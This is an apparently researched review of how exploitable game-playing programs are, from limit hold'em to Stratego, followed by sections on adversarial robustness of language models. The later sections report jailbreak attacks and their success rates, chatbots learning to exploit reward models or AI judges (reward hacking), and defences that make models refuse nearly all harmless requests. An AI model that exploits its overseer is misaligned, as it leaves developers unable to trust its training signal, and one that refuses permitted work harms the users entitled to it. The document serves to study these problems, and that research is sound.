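Poker developers have aimed at a Nash equilibrium more directly than the teams behind OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did, because a poker player whose bets follow a pattern gives away information about their cards. For one version of poker, researchers have measured how close their programs came to an equilibrium. In larger games the exploitability is mostly unknown, and some of the best poker programs of 2016 turned out to lose more against the opponent that best exploits them than a player who folds every hand would lose.

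### Cepheus and limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, five shared cards are dealt face up during the hand, and there are four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of each bet, so a player has at most three options: fold, call or raise. The two-player limit game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019).

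In 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin published Cepheus, which plays this game from a stored table of probabilities. They computed the table with CFR+, a faster form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits a hobbyist with discovering CFR+ and lists three changes from the original method.

The first change helps actions recover from a bad start. Under ordinary CFR, an action that does badly for a long time builds up negative regret, and the player doesn't use it again until that total rises above zero. If raising with a certain hand is 100 points behind and starts to gain 1 point a round, it needs about 100 rounds to recover. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every round, so a single good round is enough. Second, the two players update in turn instead of at the same time. The third change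 gives later rounds more weight in the final average. Round 1,000 counts a thousand times as much as round 1, and the first half of the run contributes only about a quarter of the result.

The computation took more than 900 years of processor time, and the finished strategy fills 11 terabytes. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) reports that the strategy's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. If the big blind is $10, a perfect opponent would win about one cent a game.

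The researchers called the game "essentially" solved because a gap this small would be hard to detect in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games. Over that many games, a perfect attacker would finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead of Cepheus on average. If the result of a single game typically varies by about five big blinds, luck would typically move the total by about 39,000 in either direction, so that lead would be slightly too small to show with 95% confidence that the attacker had an edge.

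*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* describes Cepheus as a strategy that will at least tie in the long run against anyone. This is a slight overstatement, because a perfect opponent would win very slowly. Other papers call the game "weakly" solved, meaning that the strategy is good from the start of the game but not necessarily in positions that its own earlier choices rule out.

The original proof for CFR+ used a standard theorem that links low regret to low exploitability, but that theorem does not apply when the players update in turn. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm constructed a sequence of updates that left both players with zero regret but high exploitability. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof and recovered the original error bound. The gap did not affect the exploitability figure for Cepheus, because a best-response calculation measures the finished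 strategy directly.

A calculation over the whole game gives a program's exact exploitability, but in larger games researchers can only bound it. An attacker's average winnings give a lower bound, as in Go, because a better attacker might win far more. An upper bound is a proof that no opponent can win more than a certain amount. A high lower bound shows that a program is unsafe, but only a low upper bound can show that it is safe, and almost every figure available for a large game is a lower bound.

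### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

Two-player no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has more than 10^160 decision points. For years the leading programs at the Annual Computer Poker Competition solved a simplified version with only a few bet sizes and translated each real bet into the nearest of those sizes. They also treated groups of similar hands as a single hand ("card abstraction").

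In 2016 less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three programs in each of their matches. This shows that they were about equally good against one another, but not how far all of them were from an equilibrium. To find out, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an attacker that needs no training. It can ask the program under attack what it would do with any hand, but it does not see the program's actual cards. On each of its turns, it does the following:

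1. It updates the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the opponent could hold. If the opponent has just raised, hands with which it would often raise become more likely.
2. It calculates its chance of winning, w, if nobody bets again and the players simply turn over the remaining cards.
3. For each bet size it is considering, it works out how often the opponent would fold, f, and its own chance of winning against the hands that would not fold, w′.
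4. It picks the option with the highest expected winnings, or folds if every option has a negative value.

With P chips in the pot and c chips needed to call, the expected winnings are

calling: w · P − (1 − w) · c

betting b: f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + b) − (1 − w′) · (c + b)]

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 big blinds. If the attacker bets 10, the opponent folds 60% of its hands, and the attacker has a 20% chance of winning against the hands that call. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4, so the attacker bluffs. If the opponent folded only half its hands and the other numbers stayed the same, the bet would be worth 3 and the attacker would check.

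The method is "local" because it looks only one action ahead and assumes there will be no more betting. That assumption is often wrong, so the attacker misses opportunities. But it always plays legal poker, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response and are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016, and two older University of Alberta programs, both called Hyperborean. They also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but is limited to four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. The table shows how many big blinds the attacker won per hand. In the rows marked "last two rounds", the attacker only checked or called before those rounds.

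| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

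A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, because the forced bet is one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others. Allowing for sampling error, each competition program lost at least 3.18 big blinds per hand to its best attacker, more than four times as much. These programs came from strong research teams and used the same family of algorithms as Cepheus, but they had solved a simplified version of the game they were playing.

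Most of the loss came from card abstraction, in which the programs treated different hands as the same hand, while the attacker's play depended on its exact cards. Pot-sized and all-in bets were enough for the attacker to win most of the money, and the programs' simplified games almost always included these bets, so the programs could respond without translating them into other bet sizes.

The program without card abstraction had the opposite problem. Its strategy was good in a smaller game with only four actions but gave little protection in the larger one, as in rock-paper-scissors with the well added. An attacker limited to those four actions lost 0.54 a hand, but one that could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds won 2.40. A minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and an all-in bet were enough to win 1.85. A gentler method of translating bets from outside the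 smaller game reduced the program's loss from 2.40 to about 1.98.

A failed attack can be misleading, as it was with the same program. Lisý and Bowling could compute a true best response within the program's own four-action game, and it won 0.09 a hand. Local best response lost 0.54 a hand in that game, so its result was not a useful measure of how exploitable the program was.

Extra options could also make the attacker worse. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won less from both Hyperboreans than when it could only fold or call. It bet as soon as a bet looked profitable, even when waiting would have let it learn more or win a bigger pot. Timbers and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the list of allowed bets one of the method's main faults.

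Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response than Act1 did. Lisý and Bowling conclude that performance in matches can differ from performance against this attacker. These results don't show that Act1 is less exploitable, since a different attacker might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

### What DeepStack and Libratus changed

DeepStack and Libratus, two programs from 2017, avoided much of this problem by computing parts of their strategy during play. This let them account for the exact cards on the table and the bet their opponent had just made, however unusual.

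This is harder in poker than in Go. Suppose a program reaches the last round, assumes its opponent is bluffing half the time, and concludes that it should always call. An opponent who knows this can stop bluffing and bet only with strong hands, and the program will lose every time it calls. A safe method therefore requires that, with each hand the opponent might hold, the opponent can earn no more against the new strategy than against the original one.

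*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes the approach used in Libratus, which starts from a strategy for a simplified game and solves the later parts again in more detail. The paper tests the approach on shortened forms of no-limit hold'em, where the researchers could calculate exploitability. The provably safe version of their main method lowered exploitability in every case. A more aggressive version, which departed slightly from the theory, raised it in at least one case.

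DeepStack has no complete strategy prepared in advance. At every decision it solves the next part of the game and uses a neural network to estimate what the hands are worth beyond that point. *DeepStack* (2017) proves that after d of these steps, exploitability is no more than

(d + 1) · k / √T + (2d + 1) · j · ε

T is the number of rounds of regret minimisation in each step, ε is the error of the value estimates, and k and j are constants that depend on the game and how the program divides it up. After three steps, the limit is 4k/√T + 7jε. Running four times as many rounds halves the first term but does not change the second, which depends on the network.

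This is an upper bound in form, but nobody can calculate a number of big blinds from it, because the theorem does not supply values for k and j. ε would also have to cover the network's error in every situation that matters, including those an attacker might steer towards, so an average error on test hands would not be enough. Timbers and colleagues count DeepStack and Libratus as strong partly because theory guarantees that they converge to an equilibrium, but that guarantee applies to ideal versions with as much computation as they need.

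DeepStack's developers also tested it against local best response, and DeepStack won, a better result than the competition programs achieved. But local best response, when limited to the wrong bets, also lost to the four-action program, so its loss to DeepStack is weak evidence that no other attacker could win.

A later method greatly reduced the computation needed for solving during play. The program looks only a limited distance ahead and assumes the opponent can choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) tested this in a two-round version of no-limit hold'em, where an opponent made a bet of three-quarters of the pot that the program had not prepared for. Exploitability fell as the researchers gave the opponent more ways to continue. Solving to the end of the hand would have required handling a part of this shortened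 game about 10,000 times as large.

### What beating professionals shows

Both programs beat professional players by statistically significant margins, so they were very likely better than those players over the hands they played. These results do not limit how much a different opponent could win against the programs.

Timbers and colleagues give a small example from Leduc poker. A near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips a game from a program trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A best response would have won 2.39 a game on average over the two seats, more than three times as much. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit its opponent's mistakes, so its winnings can greatly understate how exploitable the opponent is.

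Professionals look for mistakes, and they had money and reputation at stake, so their failure is some evidence against weaknesses that a person could find and use in a few weeks. But they couldn't look up what the program would do with each of the 1,326 possible hands, which local best response relies on. Libratus also changed during the match. Each night, it computed better responses to bet sizes the professionals had been using, so a gap they found one day might have closed by the next. This is a sensible defence for a deployed program, but it makes the match less informative about how exploitable any single version was.

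### Pluribus and six-player poker

In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had built Libratus, introduced Pluribus, which plays no-limit hold'em against five opponents. Pluribus still used regret minimisation and self-play, which had worked well in practice, but Brown and Sandholm did not claim that it played an equilibrium. With more than two players, no known method finds an equilibrium efficiently in a game of this size, and even playing an exact one would not guarantee the program its equilibrium payoff.

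Brown and Sandholm instead aimed to beat elite human players consistently. They tested Pluribus in two formats, one copy against five professionals and five copies against one professional, and it won in both. Neither format tested how much the program could lose if several opponents changed their play at once.

### DeepNash and the size of Stratego

Stratego has only two players, so the minimax guarantee applies again, but it hides far more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece reveals its rank only when it fights. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in hold'em. A program can't keep a probability for every arrangement, as local best response does for every hand the opponent might hold, or a value for every arrangement, as DeepStack does for those hands.

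*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned by regularised self-play and used no search. Training ran in rounds, and the policy from each round became the reference policy for the next. A player lost reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy would, and its opponent gained the same amount, which kept the game zero-sum.

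The researchers illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If the first reference for both players is heads 99.9% of the time, training settles at heads 89.6% of the time for one player and 26.3% for the other. The player at 89.6% would still lose 0.79 a game on average to a best response. Repeating the calculation with the same settings gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third.

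In small games solved exactly, this process provably converges to an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues go further and say that DeepNash converges to an ε-equilibrium in Stratego and is robust against opponents who try to exploit it. But they do not give a value for ε, and every pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if ε is large enough. Yu and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee assumes an exact solution in every round and does not directly apply to a version that uses neural networks.

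DeepNash also needed repairs to address a weakness that an opponent could have exploited. Its network gave a small probability to every legal move, including terrible ones, so an opponent could avoid fights, shuffle pieces back and forth, and wait for a blunder. If the chance of a blunder is 0.1% per move, a player who makes 1,000 moves per game will blunder at least once in 63% of games. The researchers removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities.

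DeepNash's developers added two further corrections, one for obvious mistakes and one for facts about pieces that the network tended to forget. Both seemed to prevent mistakes that had appeared in games against people but that self-play testing had missed, though neither noticeably improved DeepNash's results against an uncorrected copy of itself. The memory correction might also have created a new weakness. For example, it assumed that a player would always attack a known marshal with a spy if possible, so an opponent who knew this could have held the spy back to make DeepNash conclude that the piece was not a spy.

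In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games platform, and ranked third there. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Gravon games were an easy test. Most strong players had left the site, and those who remained did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and reuse it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

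DeepNash's exploitability in the full game remains unknown. Perolat and colleagues say that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego. Training an attacker against the finished program would still have given a lower bound on exploitability, but they do not report doing so. An outsider probably can't do it now, because when Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match, the company replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

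Some evidence about the training method comes from liar's poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program trained with DeepNash's algorithm, and a set of attackers that each learned to beat a frozen version of it from one seat. The attackers won about 1.0 a round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later versions. Some of these winnings may reflect the value of the seat, and a stronger attack might win more. The results suggest that this training method reduces exploitability, but not that it brings exploitability close to zero.

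### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, is much stronger than DeepNash. It cost less than $8,000 to train, while they estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos also learns by regularised self-play, with updates and a penalty that both start large and shrink as it improves. The researchers report that weakening the penalty too quickly made the program predictable and often easy to exploit.

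In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran of the game calls the best player ever. The researchers designed the match to give him a chance to find weaknesses. They told him the program would not adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

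The match against Niemeijer is a better test than any that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar faced in public, because a top player knew he was facing a fixed opponent and had time to prepare. But 20 games is not many, especially when Ataraxos chooses a new arrangement of pieces for each game and randomises its moves. A later revision of the paper adds results from Barrage, a smaller form of Stratego. Niemeijer lost his first 50-game series to a version of Ataraxos without search, by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. Despite what he had learned, he then lost by more, 31 to 14 with 5 draws, to a version that searched but used the same arrangements.

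Sokota and colleagues also played 22 saved versions of Ataraxos against one another, and later versions generally beat earlier ones. This suggests that training did not keep cycling through the same strategies. But all 22 versions came from one training run, so they are unlikely to include a specialised attacker.

One experiment with Ataraxos's search accidentally produced something close to such a specialist. Before each move, Ataraxos simulates play up to 40 moves ahead, with its own network choosing moves for both sides, and uses the network to estimate who is winning in the resulting positions. A penalty keeps its choice close to what the network would have played without search. When the penalty was removed, Ataraxos's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, far below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had become fitted to quirks of the network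 that other opponents did not share. The attacker that beat KataGo has the same problem against humans, who do not share KataGo's quirks.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Ataraxos against a trained attacker. Such a test would be fairly cheap. The code is public, and researchers could retrain the program if needed. The attack on KataGo took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the same share of Ataraxos's training would cost about $1,100. That figure is more realistic for attacking the network without search, because search makes each move take about 300 times as long.

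### Which programs have a measured bound

| Program | Best evidence about exploitability | Figure for the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Exact calculation | 0.001 big blinds a game |
| Hyperborean, Slumbot, Act1 | Successful attacks by local best response | At least 3.2 big blinds a hand |
| DeepStack | Failed attack by local best response, and a theorem with unknown constants | None |
| Ataraxos | A champion failed to exploit it in 20 games | None |
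| Libratus | Matches against professionals, and exact tests of its method in smaller games | None |
| Pluribus | Matches against professionals | None |
| DeepNash | Matches against people and other programs | None |

Only Cepheus has a useful upper limit on how much an opponent can win. A crude automated attacker tried and failed to exploit DeepStack, and a human tried and failed to exploit Ataraxos. For Libratus, Pluribus and DeepNash, the evidence about the complete program comes from matches, although Libratus's professional opponents certainly looked for weaknesses.

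A program built to approximate an equilibrium can still be easy to exploit, as were the competition programs that lost more than three big blinds a hand. Cepheus's developers, by contrast, solved the whole game and then checked the solution. Nobody has done this for no-limit hold'em, Stratego or Go, which are far larger games.

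## Whether more capable and more general systems will be robust

A chatbot has to respond to any text a user types, so nobody can solve its task the way Cepheus's developers solved limit hold'em. Predictions about how robust such systems will become therefore rest on less direct evidence. Some researchers expect weaknesses like KataGo's to fade as AI becomes more capable. Others expect worst-case performance to keep lagging behind average performance. Still others think developers can make systems robust if they train for it and accept the trade-offs.

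### What the game results suggest about stronger systems

KataGo loses by failing to protect a ring of stones, which a novice can learn to do, so its losses look like incompetence. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit whose researchers worked on the attack, sets out the view that current systems do well at particular tasks without being truly intelligent, and that AI capable enough to transform society would no longer have such gaps. KataGo, for instance, struggles with positions that require careful counting, and a system that could really count would presumably not lose this way. Greater capability does sometimes bring robustness; for example, pre-training makes image classifiers harder to fool.

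FAR.AI's researchers find it plausible that more capable and more general systems will be robust, but they are deeply uncertain. People may have blind spots that nobody has found, because experiments on humans are expensive and brains are harder to search for errors than neural networks. The cyclic attack also worked poorly against one of KataGo's weakest networks, which counts against a simple link between strength and robustness.

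The researchers lean towards thinking that worst-case performance will keep lagging. Their best argument is that Go should have been an easy case for the defender. KataGo trained only to beat an opponent, while a chatbot's developers also want it to be helpful, polite and cheap to run. KataGo could also search ahead, which most systems in 2023 could not do in any comparable way. It still had a serious weakness despite both advantages, so systems without them should be less robust.

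They also point to image classifiers, where researchers had worked on the problem for almost ten years. By early 2023, the best classifier labelled 91.0% of photos correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. DensePure, a leading defence, could guarantee a correct label for 77.8% of photos if an attacker made tiny changes to the pixels. For changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that AlexNet had scored on unaltered photos in 2012. DensePure was also less accurate on ordinary photos, at 84%, which undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI's researchers call this loss a "robustness tax".

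*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models remain vulnerable partly because developers patch them after each attack instead of training them against an opponent that adapts. In tests on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), prewritten attacks got harmful responses 74% of the time from the original model, 51% after training on fixed attacks, and 37% after training against an adapting attacker. This supports the idea that the right kind of training improves robustness, though a model that gives harmful responses to 37% of these attacks is still far from robust.

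### FAR.AI's 2023 forecast

In March 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. They would count the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a much lower bar than zero exploitability. Even a Go program that lost every game would meet it, because losing at Go is not a catastrophe. An attacker could also still trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources, provided the damage was not permanent and the attacker eventually ran out of ways to exploit the system.

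They put only 20% on an early solution because a decade of research had made limited progress, although a breakthrough was always possible. They based the 45% on the greater effort they expected once a large part of the economy depended on vulnerable AI, and AI systems might do some of the research themselves. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent. For decades codebreakers kept up with codemakers, and they broke a 1975 standard cipher in 1999, but its 2001 successor still appears secure.

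The 35% comes from the possibility that attacks improve as fast as defences. Humans are intelligent and evolved among others who tried to deceive them, yet some are still manipulated into giving their savings to cults.

These estimates were subjective, and they predate the attempts to defend KataGo and nearly all the language-model experiments below. In a talk the following month, Gleave said he expected the systems just before transformative AI to be vulnerable, though superintelligent ones might not be.

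### Why an exploitable overseer is the main worry

FAR.AI's researchers worry more about a system in training exploiting the AI that oversees it than about outsiders tricking a finished system. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses the reward model scores highly.

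This puts the reward model in the position of KataGo. While the reward model stays fixed, the chatbot faces a single-player problem, and the optimal solution includes any response that the reward model overrates. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the chatbot can learn to give these responses without intending to deceive. In work on summarising text, reward models gave high scores to gibberish. Developers usually limit the problem by penalising the chatbot for departing too far from its original behaviour.

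The FAR.AI essay rates the risk as high for any method in which an AI overseer supplies the training signal. This includes scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge work they cannot check unaided, for instance by having two systems debate. The risk is lower when a system learns by imitating people, because such a system gains nothing by fooling an overseer. It is also lower for tools that only inspect a system after training, though developers may reintroduce it if they keep adjusting the system until it passes.

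An exploited overseer could leave developers with a system that scores well but has learned the wrong goals. An outsider who tricks a system that has good goals can also do harm, but that system might be able to help repair itself.

One objection is that developers can update overseers. They can collect new human judgments as the chatbot changes and use each exploit people notice as training data. The reward model then has to be accurate only for the responses the chatbot currently gives, and poor robustness mainly means paying for more human judgments. The number needed depends on how well the reward model generalises. If it has to see every variant of an exploit separately, as the repaired KataGo seemed to with different rings, developers could need a very large number of judgments. The method also fails if the chatbot's responses fool the people judging them.

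FAR.AI's researchers suggest making training tolerate some exploits. Whenever developers update the reward model, they could return the chatbot to an earlier version so that it does not keep what it learned from the old reward model's errors. They would then only have to keep the same exploit from working repeatedly. Gleave prefers this approach because he thinks solving robustness is probably intractable.

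### Model size, adversarial training and reasoning time

If robustness improves more slowly than capability as models grow, the gap between average and worst-case performance will widen. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how often attacks succeeded against language models of different sizes. Without safety training, larger models were sometimes, but not reliably, harder to attack. Attackers who used more computation succeeded steadily more often, even against models trained on examples of attacks (adversarial training).

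In the models tested, the attacker had the advantage, because attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. On a task involving spam, an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing its computation more slowly than the defender did. If, hypothetically, the computation an attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender that used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

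However, this advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to learn a defence, and they often generalised better to a kind of attack they had not trained on. If the trend continues, defenders of very large models might eventually have the advantage, but the experiments do not show at what size that would happen.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It measured both how often an attack worked and how much computation it used. Attacking a larger model took more computation, but the model's resistance did not improve to the same degree, and the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. The extra computation required is still useful protection against people with small budgets.

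Giving models time to reason has helped more consistently. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Allowing more computation per answer made them more robust in many of the settings tested and also improved their ordinary performance. In several other settings, extra computation did not help.

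In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could see the model's intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the model less robust. The benefit therefore depends partly on hiding the reasoning, and Wu and Xiang warn that attackers can sometimes extract it anyway. Models that use outside tools while they reason may also be vulnerable.

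*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation for reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions more when the attack is more like the model's training data. Models that are already robust, for example after adversarial training, therefore gain the most. In the experiments, less robust models also gained when the researchers weakened the attack enough to bring it closer to the training data.

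Go fits this account fairly well, since extra search helped KataGo much more against the gift attack than against the rings. Longer reasoning can correct an isolated mistake, but may not correct one that affects every step of the reasoning.

Overall, these studies support training for robustness rather than waiting for larger models to acquire it. But they are limited evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, because the named Qwen models are far smaller and o1-preview is an early reasoning model.

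### An equilibrium theorem for language models

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, applies the minimax argument to language models. One model plays both attacker and defender in a game. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the safeguards, the defender responds, and a separate judge model scores the result. About half of the 26,000 training requests are harmless, so that the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything.

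In the idealised game, an unsafe response scores −1 for the defender, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a bare refusal scores 0. The attacker gets the opposite score. Liu and colleagues prove that if both players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that at equilibrium some prompt gets an unsafe response. An attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other, so the defender must already be scoring −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by switching, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium.

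This treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, while language models normally pick one of several possible responses at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which refusing is the best possible response. The defender could then give a harmful answer to some other prompt one time in ten and still be playing an equilibrium strategy. If its remaining answers to that other prompt score 0.5, it averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. The attacker does better with the original prompt, so fixing the flaw would not improve the defender's score. Refusing everything is also an equilibrium strategy, although it would make the defender useless as a chatbot.

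Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, note that Self-RedTeam's guarantee holds only on average. They use the stricter subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible even to prompts the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe response, every response the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe. This closes the gap in the theorem, but the equilibrium is harder to reach, and they say that computing it exactly is generally intractable for language models. They instead train the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns, and the defender learns only from prompts that appear in training.

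Both theorems describe an exact equilibrium of a game with a correct judge, and neither shows that training reaches one. They cover only prompts that the game's attacker is allowed to send. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these limits on convergence and on the attacker's prompts. They also note that the theorem would need strict rules to keep those prompts relevant to the original request, whereas their training uses penalties.

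### What happened when researchers attacked the trained models

During training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless responses nearly 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues then tried three automated attacks that adapt to the model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Qwen2.5 model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
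| 7 billion parameters | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| 14 billion parameters | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

Training helped in every case, but the models still fell far short of the theorem's guarantee. The smallest improvement against X-Teaming, a fall in attack success from 88% to 80%, is uncertain because it reflects only four fewer successes out of 50 harmful requests.

X-Teaming attacks over several turns of conversation, while the training game had only one turn, so its success shows how an attacker can win with options that the game left out, like the well in rock-paper-scissors. PAIR uses ordinary single prompts, so its successes are harder to explain this way and suggest that training had not reached an equilibrium.

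Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared Self-RedTeam with their own method, AdvGame, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue against making the game zero-sum, because the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. It also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, so the defender does not have to practise writing attacks.

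| Attack on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| TAP | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| GCG | 62% | 23% | 25% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 56% | 41% | 11% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against attacks written in readable language, which it was designed to stop, but no better against GCG, which produces unreadable text and needs access to the model's weights. The test in the last row favours AdvGame because its defender had trained with that attacker. PAIR succeeded against Self-RedTeam about twice as often here as in Liu and colleagues' test, so the percentages depend heavily on the test conditions.

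The AI judge is another weak point. Paulus and colleagues found that AI judges compare two responses more reliably than they score one. When they had AdvGame's judge score each response separately, training rewards looked better, but attacks on one benchmark succeeded 31% of the time instead of 9%. They think the models had learned to exploit the judge, which is the overseer problem that worried FAR.AI. The similar self-play method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also depends on an AI judge, which scores each response from 1 to 5.

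Liu and colleagues give good evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains do not come only from fooling its judge. The models also improved according to judges not used in their training, and on tests with predefined labels. But the theorem holds only if the judge makes no errors an attacker could find, and agreement between judges on average cannot establish that.

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame all penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, so even with a perfect judge, training would aim at a slightly different equilibrium. If the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results. With β = 0.1, the odds of a response relative to one that scores 1 point higher fall by a factor of about 22,000. Harmful responses can therefore become very rare, but their probability never reaches zero.

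### Attackers that run out of ideas

A defender can also seem safe because its training partner has stopped finding new attacks. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 known tactics and found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, but the attacks were still only as varied as if the attacker had used 4.6 tactics equally often.

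*DACE* (2026) describes two ways this kind of training drifts from equilibrium. The attacker settles on a few successful types of attack, and the defender forgets how to handle earlier ones. The paper proposes rewarding the attacker for variety and continuing to bring back old attacks, as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar continued to play their past opponents. This should reduce forgetting, but the defender can still practise only against attacks that someone has found.

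*CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds of training between an attacker and a defender. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but its successes became less useful, with their average rating for convincingness falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The change between rounds also shrank from 23 to 10 percentage points, which *CHASE* interprets as a sign of convergence. Two differences are too few to show convergence, and an attacker that seems to have stalled may still improve sharply, as the one trained against KataGo did.

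### How far the comparison with Go holds

In some respects, language models are harder to defend than Go programs. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from on each move, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) could receive 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Attackers in the game Simple Push did better when they had more symbols to send, and text allows far more possible messages than that game. It is also harder to judge whether an attack on a language model has succeeded than who has won a game of Go, because people can disagree about whether a response is harmful.

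Language models also have advantages that KataGo lacked. A chatbot can refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to keep playing or resign. The chatbot also does not need to give the best response every time, as long as it avoids serious harm.

However, training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Liu and colleagues tested another defence, LLM-LAT, that made a Llama model almost completely harmless, but the share of harmless, dangerous-looking requests the model answered fell from 92% to 0.4%. AdvGame's Llama model had a smaller drop, from 99% to 70%, on a different set of harmless requests. By contrast, repairs had made KataGo only slightly weaker at ordinary Go.

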